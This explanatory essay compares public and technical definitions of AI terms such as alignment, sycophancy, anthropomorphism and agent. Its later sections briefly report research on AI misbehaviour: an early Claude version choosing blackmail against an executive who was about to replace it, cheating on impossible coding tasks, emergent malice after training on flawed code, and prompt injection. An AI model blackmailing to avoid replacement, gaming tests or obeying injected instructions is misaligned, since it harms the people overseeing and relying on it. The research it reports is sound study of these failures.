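# How "agent", "alignment", "anthropomorphism" and "AI psychosis" are defined, in public and in technical work

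## How words for AI get defined, and the technical background

The terms "agent", "alignment", "anthropomorphism" and "AI psychosis" recur in public discussion of artificial intelligence and its risks, and each has more than one meaning. Researchers, companies, journalists, doctors and lawmakers define them for their own purposes, so someone who reads one in a news story may understand it quite differently from a specialist.

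Khan and Skillings define alignment as "tweaking an AI to better produce the desired outcome" in *Your AI Glossary*, a list of 54 terms on the technology news site CNET. In research, the word usually refers to the problem of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) states that this problem "does not currently have a solution", and Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that it has no general solution. He also quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the problem, a demand that would be hard to understand from the CNET definition alone.

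It doesn't follow that the glossary is wrong. That depends on what sort of definition it offers.

### Lexical, stipulative and operational definitions

A lexical definition reports how people use a word. Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, points out that such a report is true or false, depending on whether it matches common usage. CNET's entry for "chatbot", roughly a program that simulates human conversation, is lexical, and anyone can check it by listening to how people talk. The entry for "alignment" may also match common usage, if most people who use the word mean some adjustment that improves a chatbot's manners.

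A stipulative definition is a decision about what a word will mean in a given text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) notes that it doesn't commit the person who stipulates it to earlier usage, so citing a dictionary doesn't refute it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, stipulates that "emerging risks" are those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bias in AI systems is a risk by any ordinary standard, and the 2025 edition discussed it, but it mostly falls outside the 2026 definition. Swartz warns that the usual problem with stipulations is that an author gives a familiar word a narrow meaning and a few pages later slips back into the ordinary one.

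Many technical definitions respect the central uses of a term and stipulate the rest, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called "explication". For example, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) starts from the common description of the alignment problem and then proposes a "structural definition" from economics. On this definition, misalignment arises whenever a system has the wrong objectives or whenever the human and the system hold different information. Read strictly, the second condition covers many harmless situations, though whether that is a defect depends on the definition's purpose.

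An operational definition picks out a thing by a test or measurement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy this way. Informally, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. For their measure they take a set of prompts in which the user signals a false belief, collect the model's answers, and work out how often the answers endorse the belief:

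$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers collected, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer to it, and $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0.4 means the model agrees with the false belief 40% of the time.

The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that every way of measuring length defines a separate property, but by 1953 he was lamenting that he had "created a Frankenstein". Swartz objects to such operational definitions because, if one researcher defines intelligence as the score on one test and a colleague defines it as the score on another, nobody can compare their results or argue that either test is the better test of intelligence. AI research has a mild form of this problem. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with false beliefs as sycophancy, and they acknowledge that other researchers also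 count emotional validation and unmerited praise. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Still, without some test nobody can tell whether this year's model is more sycophantic than last year's, so the inconsistency seems worth accepting, provided that people remember which test produced which number.

A legal definition is a stipulative definition with consequences for people who never agreed to it. Swartz's example, from the early 1970s, is an Iowa rule against "objectionable odors". The state's air-pollution commissioners defined these as smells that last more than three hours, occur more than once in three months, and offend 30% of at least 30 randomly selected residents. A factory whose smell offends only 29% of them doesn't violate the rule. People who draft AI laws also have to decide exactly what their terms cover. A company may face a penalty that a competitor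 with a similar product avoids because of the law's wording, whatever either company thinks the word means.

Dictionaries don't help much in court either. Canada's chief justice wrote in 1986 that "liberty" in the country's Charter of Rights and Freedoms does not mean unconstrained freedom, and a newspaper columnist later objected that this contradicted the dictionary. Swartz is surely right that dictionaries can't settle that sort of question.

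### Who defines AI words, and what for

People judge definitions by different standards because they want different things from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lexicographer aims at accuracy, a supreme court at fairness, and a mathematician at fruitfulness. Hitchcock, a philosopher who has written on how to define terms, adds the designer of a labour survey, who has to write a question that determines whether a person without paid work counts as unemployed.

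Like survey designers, researchers often need a definition that everyone applies the same way, so that other laboratories can repeat their work. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) complains that competing tests of AI agents depend on their designers' unstated assumptions about what an agent is. She also worries that the confusion will spread to the public and then into policy.

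Companies define words to describe what they are building, and their definitions differ. TechCrunch's July 2026 glossary, republished in Ukrainian as *З'явився глосарій штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), gives three descriptions of "artificial general intelligence". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once likened it to an average person you could hire as a co-worker. OpenAI's charter has a much stricter definition, requiring highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

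Companies also need definitions to decide what to disclose. In September 2026, after its agents wrote to outside websites, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Such a framework needs a precise definition of "misaligned" because somebody has to decide whether each incident should be reported. Großmann reports that OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now both use definitions that cover unauthorised or deceptive behaviour even when no harm results.

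Journalists need short definitions that a newcomer can follow on a first reading. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* justifies its list by saying that keeping up with the language has become essential to understanding AI's impacts. Clinicians need definitions they can use to decide who is ill and what treatment to offer, and two doctors who examine the same patient should reach the same answer. CNET's entry for "AI psychosis" includes a warning that the phrase is not a clinical diagnosis. Legislators need wording that courts can apply to products that don't exist yet. Swartz notes that because drafters can't foresee every case, judges keep refining terms such as "public disturbance" as new cases arrive. Dictionary makers only record usage after the fact, though readers often treat their definitions as rulings.

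### From predicting text to taking actions

Most of what people now call AI rests on the large language model, or LLM. An LLM is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* explains that the model tries to predict the next chunk of text in a sequence. These chunks are called "tokens", and each is about four characters of English. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes next-token prediction as the core training objective for many language models. To produce a reply, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

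This first stage is called pretraining. OpenAI pretrained the model behind the original ChatGPT on hundreds of billions of words from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it isn't yet good at conversation. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common online.

Developers fix this in post-training, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. From many such choices, developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. They fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose:

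$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers then adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results so they add up to one. Here $r$ is the answer's score, and a larger $\beta$ means that training favours high-scoring answers more strongly.

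The weakness of training on human choices is that people like agreement. Suppose a user states something false, the pretrained model would agree 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With $\beta = 1$, the rate of agreement rises from 30% to about 54%; with $\beta = 2$, it rises to about 76%. (The numbers are invented, but the formula is the one Shapira and colleagues analyse.) If the pretrained model gives the correct answer a high probability and agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward with $\beta = 1$ raises agreement to less than 3%. Agreement therefore increases most where the pretrained model's answer was uncertain.

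Sycophancy isn't inevitable, because the same arithmetic reduces agreement with falsehoods if the people who compare answers reliably reward accuracy. In their experiments, though, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards biased towards agreement were common, and that the bias changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose a penalty on agreement, calculated to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before RLHF. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that the flaw lies in asking which answer is better and that no number of such comparisons will remove it. The two positions are closer than they look, because the penalty corrects the reward without relying on more comparisons, and is meant only to stop RLHF from increasing sycophancy.

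A chatbot is a product built around an LLM. *AI 101* (VandeHei, 2026), a primer for readers of the news site Axios, describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as consumer products through which people interact with each company's LLM. It tells readers not to worry much about the distinction between the product and the LLM, which is fair advice for everyday purposes. The distinction starts to matter when a company puts the same LLM into a different kind of product.

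On its own, an LLM only produces text. To let it act, developers write a program around it. The program gives the LLM a description of tools, such as a web search, a calendar or a payment service, and a format for requesting them. When the LLM's output contains a request in that format, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text, and runs the LLM again on the longer text. This repeats until the output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. In VandeHei's example, a chatbot explains how to plan a holiday, whereas an agent researches the flights, compares hotels, checks the calendar and makes the booking. Bent treats LLMs with tools as a borderline case, and whether one meets her criteria for an agent depends on the details of the set-up.

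The loop changes what can go wrong. A user may notice a chatbot's false statement before acting on it, but an agent can act on the same mistake itself, for example by buying a non-refundable ticket. The agent also reads text written by strangers. Khan and Skillings warn of "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent that reads it carries them out.

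### When a difference between definitions matters

Philosophers test a descriptive definition by looking for counterexamples, which are things the definition wrongly includes or wrongly excludes. The same method works for comparing a public definition with a technical one, by looking for cases that one includes and the other excludes.

Asking those two questions will nearly always reveal some difference, since one sentence in a glossary can't contain everything in a page of mathematics. The most important question is whether the difference would mislead anyone about a risk. They might misjudge how likely some harm is, how bad it would be, who is exposed to it, or what would help. Comparing the wordings can show that a definition could lead readers to make such an error, but finding out whether they actually do takes surveys and experiments.

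The difference between the public and technical definitions of sycophancy is harmless. CNET's entry describes a tendency to over-agree with users in order to align with their views. That includes a chatbot gushing over a user's taste in music, where there is no fact to get wrong. The measure used by Shapira and colleagues would ignore this case. But someone who learned the word from CNET would still correctly conclude that a chatbot's agreement is poor evidence of being right.

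CNET's entry for "weak AI" is worse. Khan and Skillings define it as AI that focuses on a particular task and can't learn beyond its skill set, and add that most of today's AI is of this kind. That may be true if every spam filter and recommendation system counts, but the systems people argue about are what Bengio and colleagues call "general-purpose AI", which can perform a wide variety of tasks. A reader who classed ChatGPT as weak AI could reasonably conclude that it is just a program for drafting emails and no use to a hacker, but Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of attackers using AI systems in real cyberattacks.

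## Anthropomorphism, from ELIZA in 1966 to companion chatbots

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to something that isn't human. Long before computing, theologians used the word for the belief that God has a human body, and biologists later used it for crediting animals with human motives. In computing, the history starts with ELIZA, a 1966 program whose creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed by how people treated it. Since then, people have also begun to call products and sentences "anthropomorphic", uses that public definitions rarely mention.

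### ELIZA and its users

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum dates ELIZA to between 1964 and 1966 and describes it as the first program explicitly designed to interact with people. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program typed a reply.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program works. It scans the user's sentence for keywords. Each keyword has templates for splitting the sentence into parts, and each template has patterns for reassembling those parts into a reply. For "It seems that you hate me", one template matches any sentence in which "you" comes before "me" and isolates the words between them, here "hate". A pattern then produces "What makes you think I hate you". The program would do the same with any other verb, or with a string of nonsense. If it finds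 several keywords, it uses the highest-ranked one. If it finds none, it types a stock remark such as "Please go on", or returns to something the user typed earlier about "my" mother or "my" job.

ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he answers "Tell me about boats", you assume that he has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum insisted that any knowledge or insight people found in the program was "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

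Joseph Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. He also thought the program would stop seeming impressive once it was explained, because a reader who had seen the rules would think "I could have written that" and regard it as a curiosity.

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, started typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. He concluded that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This seems too strong for the evidence, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary is listening. Weizenbaum published anecdotes but no counts, so nobody knows how many of ELIZA's users held a false belief about it and how many only behaved as if they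 did.

### Wishful mnemonics and the intentional stance

Weizenbaum had worried about users, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott's paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" attacked three bad habits of his own colleagues. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, it appeared in the April 1976 issue of a newsletter for AI researchers. One of the habits was the "wishful mnemonic". A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives to part of a program. The name's meaning doesn't change how the program runs, so a procedure called UNDERSTAND would run exactly the same under any other name, but it does affect people who read the program.

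The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces McDermott's key passage, taken from a later article by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He advised the researcher to call the loop G0034 instead, and then see whether he can convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program whose grand name he thought had caused a lot of needless excitement.

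Nobody could maintain a large program full of names like G0034, but the idea still works well as a test. If a company announces that its model "reasons" before it answers, a reader can replace the verb and say that the model produces a stretch of G0034 text before it answers. The name "reasoning" isn't evidence that the text does the job of reasoning, so the reader can then ask what evidence the company has, and it may have plenty.

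The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended using words like "wants" and "knows" for machines, first in "Intentional Systems" (1971) and at greater length in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). If you are playing chess against a computer, you could try to predict its next move from the currents in its circuits, which Dennett called taking the physical stance, or from its program, which he called the design stance. Either would take far too long. So you assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and you expect the move a sensible player would make with that aim and knowledge. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that if it reliably predicts something's behaviour in many situations, there is no further fact to discover about whether that thing really has beliefs and desires.

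Many philosophers reject that last step, but the strategy itself is hard to do without, and you can use it without believing that the chess computer is conscious. It fails when the program has a bug, because asking what a sensible player would do then gives the wrong answer, and you have to go back to the design. To justify a word, McDermott wanted an argument that the mechanism does what its name implies, whereas Dennett asked whether the name helps anyone predict what happens next.

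### Why people treat machines as people

In the 1990s psychologists began to replace anecdotes about users with experiments. "Computers Are Social Actors" (1994), by Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber of Stanford University, tested whether findings about how people treat each other still held when a computer replaced one of the people. People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person is the one asking. In an experiment on this form of politeness, participants took a lesson from a computer and then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on a different one. Those who used the same computer gave more positive ratings.

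In another experiment, a male or female voice was enough to make participants apply familiar gender stereotypes to a computer. The participants were experienced computer users who thought it inappropriate to treat a computer socially. They reacted differently when the experimenters told them they were dealing with a programmer, so they were not just being considerate to whoever had written the program.

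These results count against Weizenbaum's talk of delusion, since people can follow social habits with a machine without believing anything false about it. The habits may also fade. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in "The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers" (2023) and didn't find the effect. She suggested that people react this way mainly to technology that is still new to them.

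The standard account of when people anthropomorphise is the three-factor theory, from "On Seeing Human" (2007) by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo.

- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People reason about unfamiliar things from what they know best, which is being human, and correct the result if they have something better to go on. Children have fewer alternatives and anthropomorphise more. A chatbot that writes fluent prose in the first person brings knowledge about people to mind at once, while few users know enough about next-token prediction to correct it.
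- **Effectance motivation.** This is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. Treating a thing as if it had intentions gives an explanation of sorts, so people do it more with things that behave erratically. In later work, Waytz and colleagues found that people whose computers broke down more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own.
- **Sociality motivation.** This is the need for company. People who lack it are readier to find it in pets and gadgets.

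The theory predicts what makes a chatbot seem more or less human-like, but not how human-like a given chatbot will seem to a given person. It also predicts that the loneliest customers of companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners, will be the most inclined to see the chatbot as a person. These customers probably also have the most to lose if they are wrong.

### Three meanings of the word

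Epley and colleagues described anthropomorphism as something that happens in a person's mind. People writing about AI now also use the word for two other things, and it helps to name each one.

Anthropomorphic belief is a user's belief that the machine has feelings or a mind. Anthropomorphic design means giving the product human features, such as a human name, a warm voice, the word "I", or a message that reads "I missed you". Anthropomorphic description means other people writing about the machine in human terms, as when a programmer names a procedure UNDERSTAND or a reporter writes that a chatbot "panicked".

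Each of these can occur without the others. People plead with old cars to start, though no engineer designed them to seem human. Chess commentators say that a computer "wants" to trade queens, though hardly any listeners think it wants anything. A user of a companion app may know that it is software and still enjoy being called "darling".

The CNET glossary covers only belief and the behaviour that goes with it. Khan and Skillings define anthropomorphism as humans attributing humanlike characteristics to inanimate objects. Their examples for AI are a user who thinks a chatbot is sentient or has feelings, and one who treats it like a friend or a therapist. This matches the word's traditional meaning. But someone who learned the word here would conclude that anthropomorphism is a mistake users make, to be fixed by correcting the users. They wouldn't learn that a company could reduce it by changing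 how its product writes, or that the word also applies to verbs in news stories about AI, which some newsrooms now have style rules about.

The most familiar anthropomorphic description is "hallucination". In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without an external cause. Around 2000, computer vision researchers were using the word for a desirable ability of software to fill in plausible detail in a blurred photograph of a face. With LLMs, it came to mean a false statement that reads like a true one.

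Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, object that the word "hallucination" obscures how LLMs produce false statements. An LLM produces real and invented citations in the same way, by predicting what text comes next. "Hallucination" suggests a mind that normally perceives the facts and occasionally loses touch with them, so that a cure should return it to normal. This objection is fair, but they also claim that readers apply the label according to whether an output is useful rather than whether it is correct, which seems wrong as an account of ordinary usage. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent court case has made an error whether or not it helps her client.

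The alternatives to "hallucination" also have problems. Some researchers prefer "confabulation" and argue that the outputs it describes can be valuable, for example in storytelling. But that word comes from medicine too, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with false recollections without meaning to deceive. "Fabrication" suggests intent, and "error" doesn't distinguish an invented source from a misspelt name. CNET's entry keeps "hallucination" and defines it as an error or misleading statement, typically stated with confidence as if correct. Its examples range from a wrong date to people who never existed. Except perhaps for "confidence", nothing in that definition requires a mind, so it is less anthropomorphic than the word itself.

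### Measuring human-like output

If anthropomorphism can be a property of a product, researchers should be able to find it in the product's output. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) list the kinds of wording that can make output seem human. They took 395 exchanges from 50 articles and social media posts that described a system's output as human-like or harmful, and labelled every expression that a reader might find human. They worked through the sources ten at a time until they found no new kinds of expression.

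The list has 19 kinds. Some are obvious, such as claims to emotions or to a body. Google's Bard, for example, wrote that incense became much better once Bard "started trying" the expensive sort. Others are easier to overlook, such as claims to privacy, remarks about the passage of time, and reciprocation, or mirroring what the user has just written. The examples of reciprocation include ELIZA's reply to a woman who wrote that her boyfriend had made her come there, which repeated her own sentence back to her.

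Disclaimers can also make a system seem human. A system that says "I'm just a language model!" denies being human, but it does so in the first person and seems to show self-knowledge. An expression of doubt such as "I don't know" may stop a user from relying on a wrong answer, but it also makes the system look like a good judge of its own limits. A developer who wants less anthropomorphism therefore can't simply add denials. DeVrio and colleagues don't say how common each kind of expression is, and their sample couldn't show it, because 15 of the 50 sources concern Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became famous in 2023 for outbursts such as "Please don't hate me".

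In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) measured how often models showed 14 behaviours, including expressing empathy, claiming a personal history and using first-person pronouns. They wrote 120 opening questions and adapted each to eight situations, from planning a trip to talking with a friend, which gave 960 conversations per model. An LLM played the user for five turns. Three other LLMs judged each reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. The researchers detected the other behaviour, first-person pronouns, with a simple word count. In one sample, the user mentions feeling anxious at parties and asks how the chatbot copes with uncomfortable situations. The chatbot replies that it takes deep breaths and sometimes steps outside for a few minutes.

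The four models tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, showed similar patterns of human-like behaviour. Only two behaviours, using first-person pronouns and validating the user's feelings or views, appeared in more than half of every model's messages. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a single-question test would miss much of what users see. Once one such behaviour had appeared, the next reply was more likely to contain another.

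These models date from 2024, and current ones may differ. The opening questions also invite human-like answers, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", so the percentages don't describe typical use.

The same team then tested whether the behaviours affect how people see a chatbot. They had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with Gemini, which they had instructed to show either many of the behaviours or few. On a five-point questionnaire about how human the chatbot seemed, the first group averaged 4 and the second 3.25. This shows that design influences perception, but not which behaviours matter, because the experiment varied them all together. A rating of 4 also doesn't mean that participants believed they were talking to a conscious being. Other experiments have tested whether humanlike wording makes people trust a chatbot more.

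Participants also wrote a short description of the chatbot, and Ibrahim and colleagues scored these with a measure called AnthroScore. It works by hiding the words for the system in a sentence and asking a small language model which pronoun best fits the gap:

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

For example, if "he" and "she" together had a probability of 6% and "it" had 3%, the ratio would be 2 and the score would be positive, meaning the sentence describes the system more like a person than a thing. For the median description in the high group, a human pronoun was four times as likely as "it", compared with three times as likely in the low group.

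Ibrahim and Cheng applied the same measure to the abstracts of 158,847 computer science papers and counted those with at least one sentence scoring above zero. The share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mention LLMs, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection of papers on language processing, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. The highest rates were in work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), ethics and dialogue systems, and the lowest were in traditional subjects such as syntax. An abstract needs only one such sentence to be counted, and some of the verbs that raise the score are standard ones for discussing LLMs. The figures show that the habit is common and growing, but not whether it does any harm.

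### The dispute over human terms in research

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist who also worked on the study of the 14 behaviours, urged caution in "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022). He argued that when you ask a person who first walked on the Moon, you are asking what they know, but when you ask an LLM, you are really asking which words are likely to follow, given the statistics of a vast body of human text, even if both answer "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan accepted that "knows" can be convenient shorthand, in the spirit of Dennett, but thought it risky for systems that imitate people this well, because it's easy to forget that it is shorthand.

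Ibrahim and Cheng think anthropomorphic vocabulary is a smaller problem than the assumptions behind it, which shape what researchers try. For example, researchers who think of a model as a kind of student give it exams written for humans. McCoy and colleagues instead started from how LLMs are trained, which is to predict text, and inferred that the models should do worse on tasks and examples that are rare in that text. They found such failures even in models built for reasoning. Similarly, when a model produces a false statement that serves a goal in its instructions, researchers who call this deception may look for an intention to deceive, or conclude that the model is deceitful in general. Ibrahim and Cheng would rather examine the training data and the effects of post-training.

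Evidence like this supports their view because it shows that researchers overlooked a better question or method by relying on the human analogy. They admit that the analogy has also been productive, since it led to having models write out their reasoning step by step, and they want researchers to use both approaches.

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for blindness to the human-like traits of other animals. He argued that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar processes are at work in both. By this reasoning, someone who refuses to call a chimpanzee's behaviour reconciliation is also making a claim that needs evidence. Denying human-like traits can be an error with AI too, but de Waal's main reason doesn't apply to chatbots, because they and people have no common ancestor. Chatbots learned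 from human text, so they might write like people without working like them inside.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a different reason to use human terms. All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They argue that pretraining teaches an LLM to simulate the many characters who appear in its training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. They accept that it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs or goals to the LLM itself, but they think it is sensible to attribute them to a character, as readers do with Hamlet, and it is the character that users interact with.

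The best evidence for the persona view comes from training models on flawed code. If developers train a model to insert security flaws into code without telling the user, it may start to express a wish to harm people in conversations that have nothing to do with code. This doesn't happen if they train it on the same code but have the user's message ask for the flaws. On the persona view, the results differ because someone who sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes bad code on request is just being helpful. The post compares this to the difference between a child who bullies others and a child who plays a bully in the school play.

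The explanation is elegant, but other researchers had already published these results, so the theory didn't have to predict them. Tice and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test. They found that adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text produced a better-behaved assistant, while adding more descriptions of badly behaved systems made the assistant's behavior worse.

Marks and colleagues also say that behaviour quite unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their theory. Possible examples include models stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answering no when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then correcting itself. They attribute such cases to the model's limited skill at portraying a character, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write chemists who get it wrong. This may well be right, but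 if every inhuman output counts as a poor portrayal, none can count against the theory. They do name one kind of output that this explanation wouldn't cover, which is text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, as if the novelist were hiding coded messages in the dialogue. They also concede that current tools may be better at finding human-like patterns inside a model than alien ones.

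Anthropic looked for such patterns directly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 171 emotion words, had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded which internal activity went with it. Then they strengthened or weakened these patterns. An early version of the model chose blackmail 22% of the time in a set of test scenarios, some of which gave it the means to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the early version's blackmail rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. The "desperate" pattern also increased cheating on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while the model's written reasoning remained composed.

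Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), concludes that people who refuse to describe a model in any human terms are likely to miss or misunderstand important behaviour. It also states that the work does not show whether the model feels anything.

If the pattern is renamed G0034, as in McDermott's test, the experiment still shows that more G0034 leads to more blackmail. The word "desperate" is justified because the same pattern responds to desperate characters in stories and to desperate emails from other people, which is considerably more evidence than there was for the label UNDERSTAND. But the word is misleading in at least one respect. A desperate person usually stays desperate for a while, whereas these patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. While the model writes a story,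 for example, they track the character's emotions. Taking "desperate" to mean a lasting mood would therefore lead to wrong predictions.

Both sides are willing to picture an LLM as something that plays a part. Ibrahim and Cheng recommend role-play, which Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023, as a less anthropomorphic way to think about LLMs, and Marks and colleagues cite the same work as a forerunner of their own. The two sides disagree about whether it's wise to discuss the part in human terms. That depends mostly on whether anything outside the character has aims of its own, which Marks and colleagues leave open. If nothing does, understanding the character's psychology should be enough to predict most of what the system does. Otherwise, a pleasant character would be false reassurance. For now, human terms seem justified where someone has shown that they predict behaviour, as with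 the "desperate" pattern, and much less so where they are based only on how a reply sounds.

### China's rules on anthropomorphic services

On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft regulation on "anthropomorphic AI interaction services". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, the draft defines these as AI products that communicate and think in ways similar to humans and that "engage in emotional interaction with humans". The Chinese text refers to products that simulate human personality, thought and communication, so officials could apply the definition without deciding whether a chatbot really thinks.

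This is anthropomorphism in the design sense, so a product can meet the definition even if all its users know it is software. The duties therefore fall on the provider. For example, the draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the draft covered services for the public in mainland China but not companies' internal tools or products for customers abroad. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the rules respond to concerns about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, particularly among minors and older adults.

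Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that five government departments jointly issued the final measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins says that providers must carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial authorities before they launch a service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* lists Article 10 as a design requirement. English accounts call the services "anthropomorphic", "humanised" or "human-like", so a reader could easily mistake one regulation for several.

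How much the rules change depends on what counts as emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the draft might cover either companion apps alone or virtually all chatbots. *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, a news report by Duball, describes the regulated products as "emotional interaction services", which sounds like the narrower reading. But the conversations Ibrahim and colleagues analysed suggest that general-purpose chatbots would be hard to exclude. None of the four models they tested was a companion app, yet all of them validated the user in more than half of their messages.

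## Agent and agentic, from a 1973 paper to consumer products

The word "agent" has never applied only to people, so calling a program an agent is not necessarily anthropomorphic, though it may look that way. The word comes from the Latin *agere*, "to do", and in that basic sense, as Benthall and Clark (2025) point out in *Validity Is What You Need*, anything that does anything is an agent. Chemists talk about bleaching agents and doctors about infectious ones. AI researchers wanted a narrower definition, and for fifty years they have disagreed about how narrow it should be.

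### From actors to agents

The computer scientist Alan Kay wrote in 1984 that John McCarthy had the idea of a software agent in the mid-1950s, and that Oliver Selfridge coined the term a few years later, when both worked at MIT. The earliest indexed publication that Bent found is the 1973 paper in which Carl Hewitt, Peter Bishop and Richard Steiger introduced the actor model. An actor is a small unit of computation. When it receives a message, it can send messages to other actors, create new actors, and change how it will respond to the next message. Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger compare an actor to a performer who "plays a role on cue according to a script", and call it an active agent.

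Companies now use "agent" in nearly the opposite sense, for software that works out what to do without a script. Programmers still build messaging services and telephone switches from actors, but hardly anyone would call those systems AI.

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, made the agent the central idea of the field. It defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) summarises the textbook's five kinds of agent. The simplest follows rules of the form "if this, then do that" and has no memory. The more elaborate kinds keep a model of their surroundings, pursue goals, weigh how good different outcomes would be, or learn from experience.

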